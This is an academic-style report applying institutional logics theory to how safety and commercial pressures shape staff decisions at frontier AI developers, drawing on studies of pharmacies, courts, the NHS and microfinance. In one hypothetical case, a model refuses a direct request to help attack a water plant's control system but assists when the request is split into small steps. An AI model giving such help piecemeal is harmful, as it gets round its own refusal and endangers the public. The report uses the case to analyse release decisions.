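# How Safety and Commercial Logics inside AI Developers Shape What Staff Do

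## What institutional logics are, and which ones meet inside an AI developer

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete to sell access to these models, and they also employ people to find out what harm a model could do and to prevent it. The two kinds of work sometimes conflict, most plainly over whether a model is ready for release. Staff then need a shared idea of what counts as a good reason and who gets to decide. Sociologists of organisations call such a shared idea an institutional logic. They developed the concept in studies of publishers, hospitals and savings banks, and have only recently begun to apply it to AI.

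### Logics and institutional orders

Accounts of institutional logics usually start with a 1991 essay by Roger Friedland and Robert Alford. They argued that Western societies contain several large institutions, such as the market and the family, and that each has a central logic, "a set of material practices and symbolic constructions" that supplies its organising principles (quoted in Berg Johansen and Waldorff, 2015, *What are Institutional Logics*). Material practices are things people do, such as approving a budget or promoting a colleague. Symbolic constructions are the titles, categories and stories that give those actions meaning.

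Later researchers more often cite the definition in Thornton and Ocasio's (1999) *Institutional Logics and the Historical Contingency of Power in Organizations*: "the socially constructed, historical patterns of material practices, assumptions, values, beliefs, and rules" through which people earn a living, arrange their time and make sense of what they do. "Socially constructed" means that people made these patterns and keep them going by acting on them. "Historical" means that a logic that governs an industry in one decade may no longer govern it in the next. *Institutional Logics*, a handbook chapter by Thornton and Ocasio (2008), uses an example that goes back to Max Weber. A woodcutter swinging an axe may be earning a wage, providing for his household or enjoying himself, and the stroke looks the same in each case.

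Institutional orders are the broad spheres of society from which people draw logics. Friedland and Alford named five: the capitalist market, the bureaucratic state, democracy, the nuclear family and Christianity. In 2004, Thornton removed democracy because she considered it an ideology that can influence both states and companies. She also stopped treating bureaucracy as unique to the state, since General Motors and the Catholic Church are also bureaucratic, and added the professions and the corporation. Thornton, Ocasio and Michael Lounsbury then added community in *Defining the Interinstitutional System*, a chapter of their 2012 book. The resulting seven orders are family, community, religion, state, market, profession and corporation.

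The 2012 chapter compares the orders in a table of ideal types, Weber's term for deliberately simplified, pure forms that a researcher can measure a messy case against. Four of the table's nine rows appear below, limited to the five orders that matter most in an AI company.

| | Market | Corporation | Profession | Community | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | Share price | Market position of the firm | Personal expertise | Unity of will; trust and reciprocity | Democratic participation |
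| Source of authority | Shareholder activism | Board of directors; top management | Professional association | Commitment to community values | Bureaucratic domination |
| Basis of attention | Status in the market | Status in the hierarchy | Status in the profession | Personal investment in the group | Status of interest group |
| Basis of strategy | Increase profit and efficiency | Increase size and diversity of the firm | Increase personal reputation | Increase standing of members and practices | Increase the community good |

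Under a market logic, authority rests with owners, who can press a company or sell its shares, while under a corporate logic it rests with the managers who run the company. The contrast between corporate and professional logics matters more for safety work. Under a professional logic, as Thornton, Ocasio and Lounsbury describe it, expertise belongs to a person and her network of peers, and an outside association governs conduct through a code of ethics. Under a corporate logic, expertise lies in the routines of a hierarchy, and managers direct the expert as an employee. So if a specialist judges a model unsafe and her manager disagrees, her opinion carries weight of its own under a professional logic, but under a corporate logic it is one input to the manager's decision.

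### Who works at a frontier developer

Job titles vary between companies, but four groups recur. Research staff design and train the models. Product staff turn them into services, set launch plans and answer to customers. Safety staff test models for dangerous abilities and build safeguards. Policy staff write the rules on permitted use and deal with governments. Many people do more than one of these jobs. The groups' work overlaps well before release, in decisions like those listed in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026): who rates a model's answers during training and what happens when raters disagree, which requests the model should refuse, which benchmarks it must pass, which harms come first in the risk assessment before deployment, and who is accountable for the result. For instance, the safety and product teams both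 have a legitimate interest in how a refusal rule is worded, because it is a safeguard for the first and a source of complaints for the second.

### Logic, incentive, culture and value

In a hypothetical case, a safety engineer gets a test result she can't explain four days before a launch. In a handful of several hundred runs, the model gave usable instructions for something it should have refused. She could ask for a delay, but she files the result for follow-up after the launch.

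One explanation is a financial incentive. She owns shares in the company, a late launch might lower their value, and nobody's bonus depends on a bug report. If that fully explains her choice, changing her pay should change it. An explanation based on institutional logics starts with what she and her colleagues accept as a reason. If everyone in the launch meeting treats "our competitor ships next week" as a reason to launch and "I can't explain this result" as something to settle later, she may file the report without thinking about her shares.

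Friedland and Alford had this difference in mind from the start. Friedland (2012) recalls their essay as an attack on the habit of explaining social life by interest and power alone. The best-known evidence comes from American publishers of university textbooks and scholarly books between 1958 and 1990, when the industry moved from an editorial logic, built on relations between editors and authors, to a market logic. Thornton and Ocasio report that competition for resources was stiffer in the editorial period, but publishers interpreted it differently and did not respond with conflict. Under the market logic, competition was milder but had more effect on firms' decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the view that economic pressure acts on people directly. The comparison spans decades, and other things changed along with the logic, though Thornton's later analysis of the publishing studies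 controlled for firms' age and size, competition and the wider economy.

The line between logic and incentive isn't clean, because the definition of a logic includes material practices, such as how a company hands out shares and promotions. Robert Jackall, whose 1988 study of corporate managers is another source of the concept, included "premiums and sanctions" in his definition. The theory adds the claim that although people pursue money and status everywhere, the prevailing logic shapes what counts as a gain and which ways of getting it are respectable. To show that a logic had an effect separate from incentives, a researcher needs cases where incentives stayed the same while the accepted reasons for acting changed, or the reverse.

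A company culture is more local than an institutional logic. If the engineer filed her report because people at this particular company never hold up a launch, then moving to a rival with different habits should free her. But she would still encounter the market's way of judging there, since logics in the sense of the 1991 essay extend across organisations. The ideal-type table lists organisation culture as one item in the corporation column, as an informal means of control. The boundary is again not sharp, because Thornton and Ocasio accept that a logic can develop within a single organisation, as well as in an industry or a whole society.

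Personal values also differ from logics. The engineer may believe, from her upbringing or her reading, that a small chance of serious harm outweighs a week's revenue, and she would believe it in any job. People can follow a logic without believing it. Thornton and Ocasio argue that people identify with a group and act as its members do, rejecting the older sociological idea that norms work because people absorb them deeply. An engineer who privately thinks the test result is noise might still ask for a delay, because safety engineers do that when they can't explain a result. *Towards a flatter ontology of institutional logics*, a review of 95 studies of universities and health care, places ideology between values and logics, describing it as a belief about the proper goals of society that individuals hold and carry into organisations, whereas logics reach individuals from the society and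 the field around them.

Many people at AI developers came to safety work with convictions about the dangers of AI, and a sceptic could say that "safety" is only the ideology of one group of employees. It has become a logic only if it is now built into rules, roles and routines that also guide colleagues who don't share those convictions.

### Two composite logics

None of the seven orders is called "commerce" or "safety", so both logics have to be assembled from parts of those orders. Researchers often do this. A study of health care by W. Richard Scott and colleagues (2000) used a combined managerial-market logic, and Sarkar and Faik note that researchers have treated academic logic as an offshoot of professional logic. The *flatter ontology* review also found that societal logics often merge into hybrids within particular fields.

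In this report, commercial logic combines the logics of the market and the corporation. People following it judge work by revenue, growth, launches and competitive position. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that, whatever frontier labs say publicly about benefiting humanity, they are private companies with multi-billion-dollar valuations, rising pay packages and a reason to beat their competitors. Shareholders and managers can disagree about how to do that, but they usually agree with each other when a staff member wants to hold back a launch, so it makes sense to treat the two logics together.

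Under safety logic, people judge work by the harm it could cause and treat preventing that harm as grounds to change, delay or stop it. This logic draws on three institutional orders, namely profession, community and state. The profession contributes the idea that trained people can recognise a danger and that their judgement should count. AI safety fits this order only loosely, because it has no licensing body that could back an engineer against her employer in the way a medical association can back a doctor. The community contributes loyalty to shared values and to the people who hold them, which can extend beyond the company. Thornton, Ocasio and Lounsbury's example of a community without a territory is open-source programmers, who cooperate across many employers. The state contributes public authority over risk. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that by the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet,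 Anthropic had brought outside evaluators, including the UK's AI Safety Institute, into its process for deploying models. This brings a government body's findings into the same discussion as the launch date.

These three strands can lead staff to different actions, even when everyone is acting for safety reasons. An employee who wants to publish a worrying result for the benefit of fellow researchers is following the community logic, while a lawyer who wants to show it only to a regulator is following the state logic.

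### Are logics too easy to find?

Researchers construct these categories, and Thornton, Ocasio and Lounsbury say that the cells of their table are for interpreting a case, not describing it. One objection is that a researcher who can choose from seven orders and combine them can find clashing logics in any office quarrel. People inside the field have made this complaint too. The organisation theorist Roy Suddaby wrote in 2010 that "any change, however slight, is now 'institutional'", a line the *flatter ontology* review quotes with some sympathy. Berg Johansen and Waldorff find the concept's explanatory power still unclear and object that many studies take the names of the orders, call them logics and then look for them. Thornton and Ocasio open their chapter by calling the term a buzzword, and they insist that an interpretive scheme is a logic only if it also confers legitimacy and gives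 people a sense of order.

Thornton, Ocasio and Lounsbury require a typology to name its constructs and predict how they relate to the outcome, in a form that evidence could refute. The publishing study met that standard reasonably well. It derived the editorial and market types from interviews and archives, then used statistical models of the timing of events to examine what led firms to replace their chief executives. The size and structure of the firm mattered in the editorial period, while competition for customers and for control of companies mattered more in the market period. The claim about logics would have failed if the same factors had been at work throughout.

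If commercial logic governs an AI developer's release, the date should move when a rival announces a launch or a revenue target approaches, and managers should make the final decision. If safety logic governs it, the date should move with test results, and someone whose authority comes from expertise should be able to stop the release. If delays occur only where a law requires them, or only among staff with nothing to lose, then law and career concerns explain the behavior, and institutional logics add little. Stating predictions in advance matters more for the safety logic than for the commercial one. The safety logic is a composite of three institutional orders and could be made to explain an expert's veto, loyalty to a colleague and mere legal compliance, so a fair test requires specifying beforehand which of these to expect.

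### Decoupling

A written rule is weak evidence that any logic guides the work, because organisations often adopt rules for the sake of appearances. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt the formal structures others expect of them, gain legitimacy and resources as a result, and keep those structures separate from their daily activity. Sociologists call this separation decoupling.

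Suppose a sheet on a café washroom door says that staff clean the room every hour, but an employee initials all the boxes at closing time without having cleaned. Her practice doesn't match the policy. If she does clean every hour, but with a product that doesn't kill the germs that make customers ill, her practice matches the policy but the policy's purpose still isn't met. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this second problem a gap between means and ends, and they consider it the more common and more consequential of the two today. It tends to arise where it is hard to tell whether the means work. They expect organisations in that position to become more complex internally, reform themselves continually and divert resources from their core goals.

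Both gaps can occur at an AI developer. It may announce a safety test and skip it under deadline pressure, or it may run every test it announced and learn little about the harm the model will do in use. Outsiders have some chance of catching a skipped test, but a test that measures the wrong thing is harder to spot, even for the people who run it.

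## How several logics coexist: the theory of constellations

In Thornton and Ocasio's history of American publishing, an editorial logic governed the industry until a market logic replaced it. Early researchers tended to describe other industries the same way. *Look What's Back! Institutional Complexity, Reversibility and the Knotting of Logics* (Nicolini, Delmestri and colleagues, 2016) summarises that work as a story of domination and succession, in which rival logics share a field (the producers, suppliers, customers and regulators in one area of activity) only until one becomes dominant. If that were right, an AI developer with both a safety logic and a commercial logic would be in transition, and the main question would be which logic survives.

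In many cases, neither logic replaces the other. In medical education, the balance between a logic of care and a logic of science shifted back and forth from 1910 to 2005, and both survived. *Serving two masters*, a study of religious research universities by De Jordy and Almond (2014), lists five common outcomes: one logic replaces the other, one dominates while the weaker one survives, people decouple policy from practice, people keep the logics in separate compartments, or the logics coexist. The study adds a sixth, in which people adopt a higher-order logic that resolves the contradiction. A developer that says it must compete at the frontier to make AI safe is offering something like this.

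Most researchers now accept that several logics can coexist over time. According to *Institutional Logics in the UK Construction Industry's Response to Modern Slavery Risk*, doctors' professional logic has persisted beside a market logic in health care because people manage the conflict between the two without reconciling them. This explanation leaves open how one person can work under both.

### Three relations, seen in a pharmacy

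Goodrick and Reay (2011), in *Constellations of Institutional Logics*, studied that problem through a historical case study of American pharmacists. They examined how the pharmacists' work changed from 1852 to the time of the study, and which logics guided it. Pharmacy suits the question because a community pharmacist sells goods, exercises professional judgement and helps run a service, often in a shop that somebody else owns.

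Research on pharmacies has traced four logics: professional, market, corporate and state. In its pure form, each implies a different rule about who may own a pharmacy: only pharmacists under a professional logic, anyone under a market logic, a chain run by managers under a corporate logic, and the government under a state logic. Goodrick and Reay concluded that several of these logics guide pharmacists at the same time, and called such a set a constellation. They argued that logics can stay active together through competition as well as cooperation. They called the competitive relation segmenting and the two cooperative ones facilitative and additive. Nicolini and colleagues don't use these labels, but their history of pharmacies contains good examples of all three.

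In a segmenting relation, different logics govern different parts of the work. In a pharmacy, for example, professional judgement governs the sale of medicines behind the counter, while customer demand governs the sale of shampoo at the front of the shop. The relation is competitive because one logic can govern more of the work only if the other governs less. In 1965 the Pharmaceutical Society of Great Britain tried to restrict the commercial part. It wanted new pharmacies to have separate premises, and all pharmacies to sell only medicines and a few traditional goods such as toiletries. Robert Dickson, retail director of the Boots chain, challenged the proposal in court. In 1968 the House of Lords ruled that the Society had no power over trade that didn't interfere with pharmacists' professional duties.

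In a facilitative relation, following one logic helps to fulfil another. The British chemists of the 1830s had no wish to become a profession and, in one historian's words, "wanted to be left alone to carry on making money". They eventually agreed to form the Pharmaceutical Society because it would protect their business and make them more respectable.

In an additive relation, people meet the demands of several logics in the same work, though meeting one demand need not help meet another. In 1880 the House of Lords ruled that a company could keep a pharmacy as long as a qualified person made the sale. A sale of medicine could then satisfy both a corporate owner and the rule that only trained people may dispense. Boots, which benefited early from the ruling, grew from ten branches in 1883 to 329 in 1906.

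Which label fits depends on how finely the researcher divides the work. The 1880 ruling looks additive if the unit is a single sale, but segmenting if it is the whole business, since the company decides where to open and the pharmacist decides what to dispense. So a claim that safety and commerce "cooperate" at an AI developer means little unless the researcher specifies the task. Different teams can set prices and write refusal rules, just as shampoo and medicines go on different sides of the counter. A launch date is harder to divide, because the evaluation and sales teams need the same two weeks.

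### Old conflicts return

Nicolini and colleagues, including Goodrick and Reay, extended the inquiry to the UK, Italy, Sweden and the USA. They gathered laws, court rulings, parliamentary debates and pharmacy journals, mostly from the past two centuries, and interviewed 34 people. They then listed 26 events that settled who could own a pharmacy, what it could sell and who could sell it, and identified at least two logics in each.

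In 1878 the Pharmaceutical Society argued that a lay owner's demands would "clash with the conscience of the professional". An Italian member of parliament made nearly the same case in 1965, warning that pharmacy could become a dishonourable trade. The British courts rejected the argument, which opened the way for chains, while Italy's parliament accepted it and passed a law in 1968 that kept chains out.

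Neither country had settled the matter for good. Italy allowed small chains in 1888 but returned to the rule of one pharmacist, one pharmacy by 1913. In 2006 its government loosened the rules again and let supermarkets sell over-the-counter medicines if a pharmacist was present. Sweden nationalised its pharmacies in 1971. In 2004 the head of a health-food company announced in a newspaper advertisement that he would break the medicines law, and then sold nicotine products. The European Court of Justice ruled against the Swedish monopoly in 2005, and a 2009 law allowed private owners again.

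The researchers conclude from these histories that a settlement can hold competing logics for decades without merging them. They call such a settlement a knot because the logics, like threads, stay visible and someone can untie them. They prefer the word to "constellation" because a knot needs a person to tie it. In their cases, lawyers, legislators and professional associations joined the logics, partly with arguments and partly with physical arrangements such as the counter or the rule that a pharmacist must be on the premises.

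A rule that no model ships without a safety lead's approval would be a knot of the British kind, in which a company owns the business and a specialist inside it must consent. But the pharmacist's position was much stronger, because a statute required her presence and a company that dismissed her had to hire another pharmacist. A safety lead whose authority rests on company policy can lose it when managers rewrite the policy.

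In the same study, Nicolini and colleagues found that people reopened settlements, or knots, less often where one institutional order clearly dominated the wider society than where none did. They count two periods of open conflict over pharmacy ownership in the United States, where market and corporation dominated, and seven in Italy, where no order did. Four Western countries are thin support for a general rule, and the researchers warn that pharmacy may be unusual. But if the rule holds for AI, a long quiet spell inside a company is weak evidence that safety and commerce have been reconciled, because commercial logic may have so much backing outside the company that nobody thinks the question worth reopening.

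An economist could object that financial interests explain these outcomes and the logics add nothing. Every member of the Italian pharmacists' association that fought liberalisation owned a pharmacy, so defending professional purity also protected members' income. Nicolini and colleagues accept that logics and organised interests often go together. Their comparison between countries partly answers the objection. Pharmacists in Britain and Italy had much the same interest in keeping chains out and used much the same argument, yet the outcomes differed, which interest alone can't explain. Differences in constitutions, courts and party politics might explain it, though, and the study can't fully separate their effects from those of the professional logic's standing.

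### Compatibility and centrality

The pharmacy studies show that logics can coexist, but an outsider can't use them to predict how much trouble this will cause in a particular organisation. In *Multiple Institutional Logics in Organizations*, Besharov and Smith (2014) tried to make such predictions possible. They argued that researchers had reached conflicting conclusions about the effects of multiple logics because the logics coexisted in different ways in the organisations studied. To capture these differences, they sorted organisations along two dimensions.

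Compatibility is the extent to which the logics prescribe consistent actions. Disagreement about goals reduces it more than disagreement about means. Capo (2025) draws on a similar distinction in *The U-shaped effect of logic multiplicity on organizational performance*, writing that clashes over an organisation's overall goals typically cause harsh conflict about its purpose and identity, while the effect of clashes over means is less clear. At an AI developer, two teams disagree about means when both want a safe launch but prefer different test methods, and about goals when one thinks the company shouldn't build the model at all.

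Centrality is the extent to which more than one logic is essential to the organisation's core work. It is low when one logic guides the core work and the others are confined to peripheral functions, such as a compliance office that product staff rarely visit. It is high when people must satisfy more than one logic to do their main job. The two dimensions give four types, each with a predicted level of conflict.

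| | Low centrality | High centrality |
|---|---|---|
| High compatibility | Dominant: no conflict | Aligned: minimal conflict |
| Low compatibility | Estranged: moderate conflict | Contested: extensive conflict |

In an estranged organisation, the logics are incompatible, but one clearly takes priority, which limits conflict. In a contested organisation, people face incompatible demands and have no accepted way to rank them.

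Besharov and Smith trace both dimensions to conditions in the field, in the organisation and among individual members. Hiring and training affect compatibility, for example, and dependence on particular funders affects centrality. Managers can therefore move an organisation from one type to another. *Combining differentiating and integrating over time to sustain multiple institutional logics*, a case study of a higher education institution, describes two ways of handling a contest between logics. Managers can separate the people or practices that follow each logic, so both are less likely to affect the same task. They can also look for solutions that serve both logics, which raises compatibility.

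The pharmacy history suggests that two logics can be compatible in one setting and not in another. The British reconciled corporate ownership with professional dispensing through a rule about who must be in the shop, while Italian law treated the two as irreconcilable for most of the twentieth century. Whether safety and commerce are compatible therefore depends on the arrangements at a given company and on the rules and customers around it.

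*Deconstructing Complexity* (Raynard, 2016) offers a typology that keeps compatibility but replaces centrality with two other conditions: whether the field has settled which logic takes priority, and whether the logics' jurisdictions overlap. This fits the launch date well, because two incompatible logics cause little trouble while their jurisdictions are separate but a good deal when both cover the choice of date.

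### One request for two more weeks

Suppose a developer has announced that a model will go on sale on 1 June. In mid-May its evaluation team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, asks to delay the release until 15 June. An engineer on the team has found that the model refuses to help attack a water plant's control system when a user asks directly, but helps when the user splits the request into small steps. She doesn't yet know how often this works. Her salary, her shares and the law are the same in all four versions. Besharov and Smith predict only the level of conflict, so the engineer's likely conduct in each version is extrapolated from their definitions.

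Start with the dominant type, and assume that the commercial logic is the one in charge. The head of product decides. The evaluation team regards its own job as protecting the product, so it argues that a news story about a water plant would cost more than two weeks of sales. If the head of product believes the estimate, she moves the date. If she doesn't, the launch goes ahead and hardly anyone objects. The engineer logs her finding as a defect, gives it a severity rating and turns to the next one. (A safety logic could also dominate. The head of evaluation would then decide, and everyone would have treated 1 June as provisional from the start.)

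In an estranged company the head of product decides too, but the evaluation staff don't accept her reasons. They think the company owes the two weeks to the people who drink the water. She thinks her job is to weigh costs to the company, so she counts harm to strangers only if it might lead to a lawsuit or a lost customer. They argue only briefly because everyone can guess the result. The engineer writes up the finding and is told she can follow it up after launch. If this happens several times, she may start to report less, make only fixes that need nobody's permission, or look for another job.

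Conflict is much more open at a contested company, where nobody has an agreed right to settle the matter. The head of product points to the date customers were given in writing. The head of evaluation points to a policy against releasing a model while a finding like this is unresolved. Each considers her own reason sufficient, so the dispute goes to the chief executive, and the result may depend on who reaches him first. The engineer can expect hostile questions about her method, so she will probably rerun the test, keep careful records and talk to allies before she files anything. She has more reason to press the point than her counterpart at the estranged company, because here she might succeed.

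At an aligned company the two heads decide together. Both believe that a model with this flaw isn't finished, and the utilities that plan to buy it would agree. They may still argue about means, such as whether the tests really need two weeks, or whether the company could launch a limited version on 1 June without access to industrial software. The engineer reports the problem to both teams the same day, and product engineers help her measure it. She risks little by speaking up. This cooperation depends on safety and business continuing to favor the same decisions, and a rival's launch in the first week of June could turn the company into a contested one. It also depends on the product staff meaning what they say. They could use the language of safety while basing every decision on revenue, a pattern that some researchers call a hijacked logic.

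In the aligned story, the company uses the limited version to try to segment what at first looked indivisible. It sells the part of the model that both teams accept and holds back the rest, so each logic governs its own part of the release. This is easier with a feature that engineers can switch off than with an ability that runs through the whole model.

An outsider could rarely tell a company's type from a single launch. The dominant and aligned companies may both move the date to 15 June without a quarrel. To tell them apart, the outsider would need to see how each handles a request that has a good safety reason but no commercial benefit. The dominant company should refuse it, while the aligned company should at least hesitate. The estranged and contested companies may both have a noisy dispute and then launch on time. Over ten such requests, though, the evaluation team should lose nearly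 all at the estranged company and win some at the contested one.

### Classifying a company before it acts

Counting wins and losses distinguishes the types, but the reasoning becomes circular if the researcher also wants to explain the losses. Someone who sees a company refuse the two weeks, labels it estranged, and then attributes the refusal to estrangement hasn't explained the refusal. This is a risk because both of Besharov and Smith's dimensions refer to what people do. For example, it is hard to judge whether safety is central to the core work without looking at how people do the work.

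A researcher can reduce the problem by classifying the company from earlier evidence of a different kind. *Centrality and compatibility of institutional logics when introducing value-based reimbursement*, a health-care study, uses the sociologist W. Richard Scott's three "pillars" of institutions, which suggest where to look. The regulative pillar consists of rules, monitoring, sanctions and incentives, so the researcher would ask who has a written right to stop a launch and what happens to people who use it. The normative pillar consists of values and norms about proper means. Evidence of these could come from hiring criteria or from the reasons staff give in planning meetings before any dispute. The cultural-cognitive pillar consists of beliefs that people share and take for granted, so the researcher could check whether everyone speaks of a launch date as fixed. A second researcher who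 doesn't know how past launches went could then assign the type, record it, and compare its predictions with the next few requests for delay.

Written rights can differ from practice, and a researcher who corrects for this by watching how people use them comes close to measuring the conduct she wants to predict. A workable compromise is to use one kind of conduct to predict another, such as using hiring and budget decisions in one year to predict launch decisions in the next. The unit of analysis is also a problem. A company might be aligned in the team that sells to banks and contested in the team that trains the next model, so a single label for the whole firm would describe neither team accurately.

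People can also change the type during a study. Smets and Jarzabkowski (2013), in *Reconstructing institutional complexity in practice*, studied banking lawyers in a global law firm and argued that constellations, and the degree of contradiction within them, are "constructed rather than given". If the head of evaluation persuades the head of product that a tested model sells better, she has made the two logics more compatible. Compatibility is then partly a result of staff conduct as well as a cause of it. In *Reflections on the 2024 AMR Decade Award*, Besharov and Smith (2025) themselves encourage researchers to examine how people handle and reshape competing demands. A type is probably best treated as a description of a specific, dated period.

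Knowing a company's type also gives little indication of which side will win. *From safety science to operational reality*, a study of how health-care organisations take up patient-safety recommendations, notes that organisations facing the same competing demands may resist, adopt selectively or blend the logics, depending partly on their capacity for compromise. Two contested companies could therefore reach opposite decisions about 15 June, and both would fit the typology so long as people at each had fought hard.

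The rival explanation, that pay and career prospects drive what staff do, is harder to rule out because the best early signs of centrality are budgets, promotions and formal powers, which are also incentives. A useful test would be a company that gives its evaluation lead a veto over launches but leaves its pay and promotion rules unchanged. Suppose the engineers there began to report more of their unexplained results, including results that could only delay a launch and earn them nothing. A shift in who decides and which reasons count would explain that change better than money would, unless the engineers had also concluded that the evaluation lead would soon be deciding their careers.

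## Field studies in other sectors: what staff do under competing logics

The engineer with the water-plant finding is hypothetical, as is her conduct at each type of company. Researchers have studied real people in comparable positions, though not at AI developers. The most useful cases come from primary care, a criminal court, genetics clinics, banks for the poor and NASA. The researchers observed people at work, interviewed them repeatedly or reconstructed decisions from archives. These methods can show how a decision came about, but they give little evidence of how often similar decisions occur elsewhere.

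### The same logics in two countries

*A Tale of Two Countries* (Boch Waldorff, Reay and Goodrick, 2013) examines how constellations of logics affect action by comparing similar primary health care initiatives in Denmark and Canada. Goodrick and Reay had introduced the idea of a constellation in their study of pharmacists. The 2013 paper combines evidence from the initiatives with evidence about each country's health system.

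Both countries had much the same logics. In Canada the professional and market logics complemented each other, and people changed how they worked. In Denmark the two were more antagonistic, and people didn't make the same changes. The researchers concluded that a set of logics can constrain and enable action at the same time, depending on how they are arranged and related.

Suppose a family doctor could hand routine diabetes checks to a nurse. If she and her colleagues see this as a way to spend more time on difficult cases and run a healthier business, both professional and commercial logics support the change. If they see it as cheap care forced on them by accountants, their professional logic gives them a reason to refuse. Their response depends on how they interpret the proposal, even when the proposal and the two logics stay the same.

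Martin, Currie and colleagues (2017), in *Institutional complexity and individual responses*, point out that incentive structures and regulation largely produced the constellations of logics in the two countries. Danish and Canadian staff therefore differed in what they stood to gain and what the law allowed, as well as in how their logics fitted together. Two cases can't separate these explanations, and this weakness matters for any claim about AI companies.

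### Borrowing a colleague's reasons

*Logics in Action* (McPherson and Sauder, 2013) is based on 15 months of observation in a drug court in the United States. A drug court offers defendants with an addiction supervised treatment in place of an ordinary sentence. Lawyers, probation officers and treatment counsellors discuss each client with the judge, and they have to agree on what to do when someone misses a test or relapses.

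"Logics in Action", McPherson and Sauder's study of a drug court, identifies four logics in the court's discussions: criminal punishment, rehabilitation, community accountability and efficiency. Staff had a good deal of choice among these logics and often argued from a colleague's. Institutional theory had led the researchers to expect that professionals would stay close to their own group's logic, or "home" logic. The logic that staff chose affected how severely the court treated a client.

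A counsellor might want to keep a client out of jail after he has missed two drug tests. She could say that jail would interrupt his treatment, but the prosecutor has heard that from her before. If she instead argues for the same outcome on grounds of efficiency, saying that a week in jail would use up a bed and bring him back to court in a month, the prosecutor may find it harder to dismiss her as soft.

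McPherson and Sauder found that this freedom had procedural, definitional and dispositional limits. The labels suggest that people have to work within the court's procedures, the accepted meanings of its categories and their own inclinations. The imagined counsellor could hardly propose a sanction the court doesn't use, or describe two missed tests as good progress. If she is known for leniency, she may also find it awkward to demand punishment. A person's position in the court matters too. In their reading of the study, Martin and colleagues note that probation officers had lower status than some other professionals in the court, but had better access to everyone's reasons because they worked between the groups.

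Zilber, in *Narrating Institutional Logics into Effect*, found that staff at a rape crisis centre told one another stories about the case at hand and worked hard to settle which logic was relevant to it. The available logics limited what staff could say but did not determine their conclusion.

The drug court study covers only one court, which is its main limit. In at least one other drug court, the counselling staff largely managed treatment, while the judge managed punishment and used judicial authority to settle the remaining disagreements. That arrangement is closer to a segmenting relation, so the free borrowing that McPherson and Sauder saw may depend on how a court runs its meetings.

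Their finding still makes it hard to identify logics from what people say. The evaluation team in the hypothetical dominant company argued that a news story about a water plant would cost more than two weeks of sales. That is a commercial argument, but the team may have cared only about the water. Product managers can do the reverse, as in a hijacked logic. To tell which logic guides someone, a researcher needs to follow that person through several disputes and compare the reasons they give with the outcomes they ask for. If the reasons change while the desired outcome stays the same, the reasons are probably borrowed.

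### When the organisation shields its professionals

An employee can borrow an argument only if she knows it and someone will listen. Martin and colleagues studied these conditions in the English National Health Service (NHS). In 2004 the government gave temporary funding to 27 pilot services that brought genetics into ordinary medicine, such as by assessing people with a family history of cancer. Clinicians led the services, and their host organisations promised to continue the successful ones. The researchers followed 11 pilots, only four of which received further funding when the money ran out in 2007. They followed those four until 2011, conducting 83 interviews in all.

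In 2006 the government told the NHS to turn a deficit of £520 million into a surplus of £250 million by 2008. It also set waiting-time targets and made more services compete for contracts. Doctors or nurses who had designed a service around good care now had to show managers and budget holders that it was worth buying. All four leaders tried to defend their original designs, with very different results. The researchers gave the four places invented names.

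| Service | Leader | Original host | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashover | Nurse-manager | Primary care organisation | Kept its funding after fundamental changes |
| Bolbourne | Family doctor | Primary care organisation | Lost its funding after six months |
| Carsridge | Clinical geneticist | Hospital | Kept its funding and its design |
| Dovington | Specialist physician | Hospital | Kept its funding and its design |

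The doctor in Bolbourne trained and advised other family doctors. She wrote a costed business case, collected grateful e-mails and newspaper coverage, and lobbied the budget holders, who wanted to see patients treated and money saved. She could show little of either. In Ashover, the nurse-manager had offered broad health advice to anyone worried about a family history of cancer. She accepted performance indicators that she disagreed with, and her service became a narrow step in a managed cancer pathway. Patients who referred themselves had once been the largest group, but by 2011 they were probably the smallest.

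Efficiency, professional rank and personality don't explain the pattern. None of the four services had good evidence that it saved money, so the budget holders weren't simply picking the most efficient ones. Bolbourne's leader was a physician, like those in Carsridge and Dovington, and national policy was giving family doctors more influence at the time. One decision-maker doubted that she had the personality to stir people up, but the researchers found that all four leaders were well aware of the risks they faced.

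Martin and colleagues attribute the difference to the host organisations. Hospitals had competed for contracts since the 1990s and had planning departments with experience of doing so. In Carsridge, the geneticist sent the planners a short report on his results, which they used in negotiations with budget holders. The primary care organisations had only ever bought services. They also had to stop running services, so the leaders in Ashover and Bolbourne lost their sponsors just when they needed help.

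The researchers use an optical metaphor to describe how an organisation can handle an outside demand. It can deflect the demand, so that staff needn't respond. It can transmit the demand unchanged and leave staff to cope, as in Ashover and Bolbourne. Or it can refract the demand, as the hospital planners did when they translated the market's requirements for the clinicians and the clinicians' case for the budget holders. The researchers distinguish refraction from decoupling because the planners linked the two sides deliberately and selectively.

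In the hospitals, a corporate logic protected a professional logic from the market. This is a problem for the composite "commercial logic", which combines market and corporate logics, and Martin and colleagues advise researchers to keep the two separate. The distinction could matter at an AI developer if a planning or compliance department translated evaluation results into terms that the sales team had to respect. That department might be the safety staff's best ally, even though it would belong to the corporate hierarchy.

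The evidence for shielding is weaker than the split in the table suggests. The original sample of 11 included five services with hospital hosts, and three of those five didn't survive in full after the pilot ended. Two of the three needed several hospitals to agree, which may have hurt their chances, though the researchers say they lack the data to show it. A small service may also survive because it is part of a large budget and nobody looks at it, whether or not a planner argues well for it. Dovington's leader said she had never dealt with budget holders directly, because her clinic was part of a larger funding package.

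### Hiring and training as a remedy

If conflict comes from what people bring to the job, an employer can try to hire different people. *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (Battilana and Dorado, 2010) examines this possibility by comparing two Bolivian lenders, Banco Solidario and Caja de Ahorro y Préstamo Los Andes. Both offered small loans to poor entrepreneurs, which had been charitable work, and meant to cover their costs from interest and repayments.

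The job of loan officer in such a bank was new. Ruvinsky's *Turning a Profit by Helping the Poor* describes radical social workers who had never expected to work in a bank, and bankers who had never expected to hold meetings in a crowded market. Banco Solidario employed people from both backgrounds. They arrived with different ideas of what a good loan was, and they clashed. The former social workers stressed access to loans for the poor, while the former bankers stressed repayment and profit.

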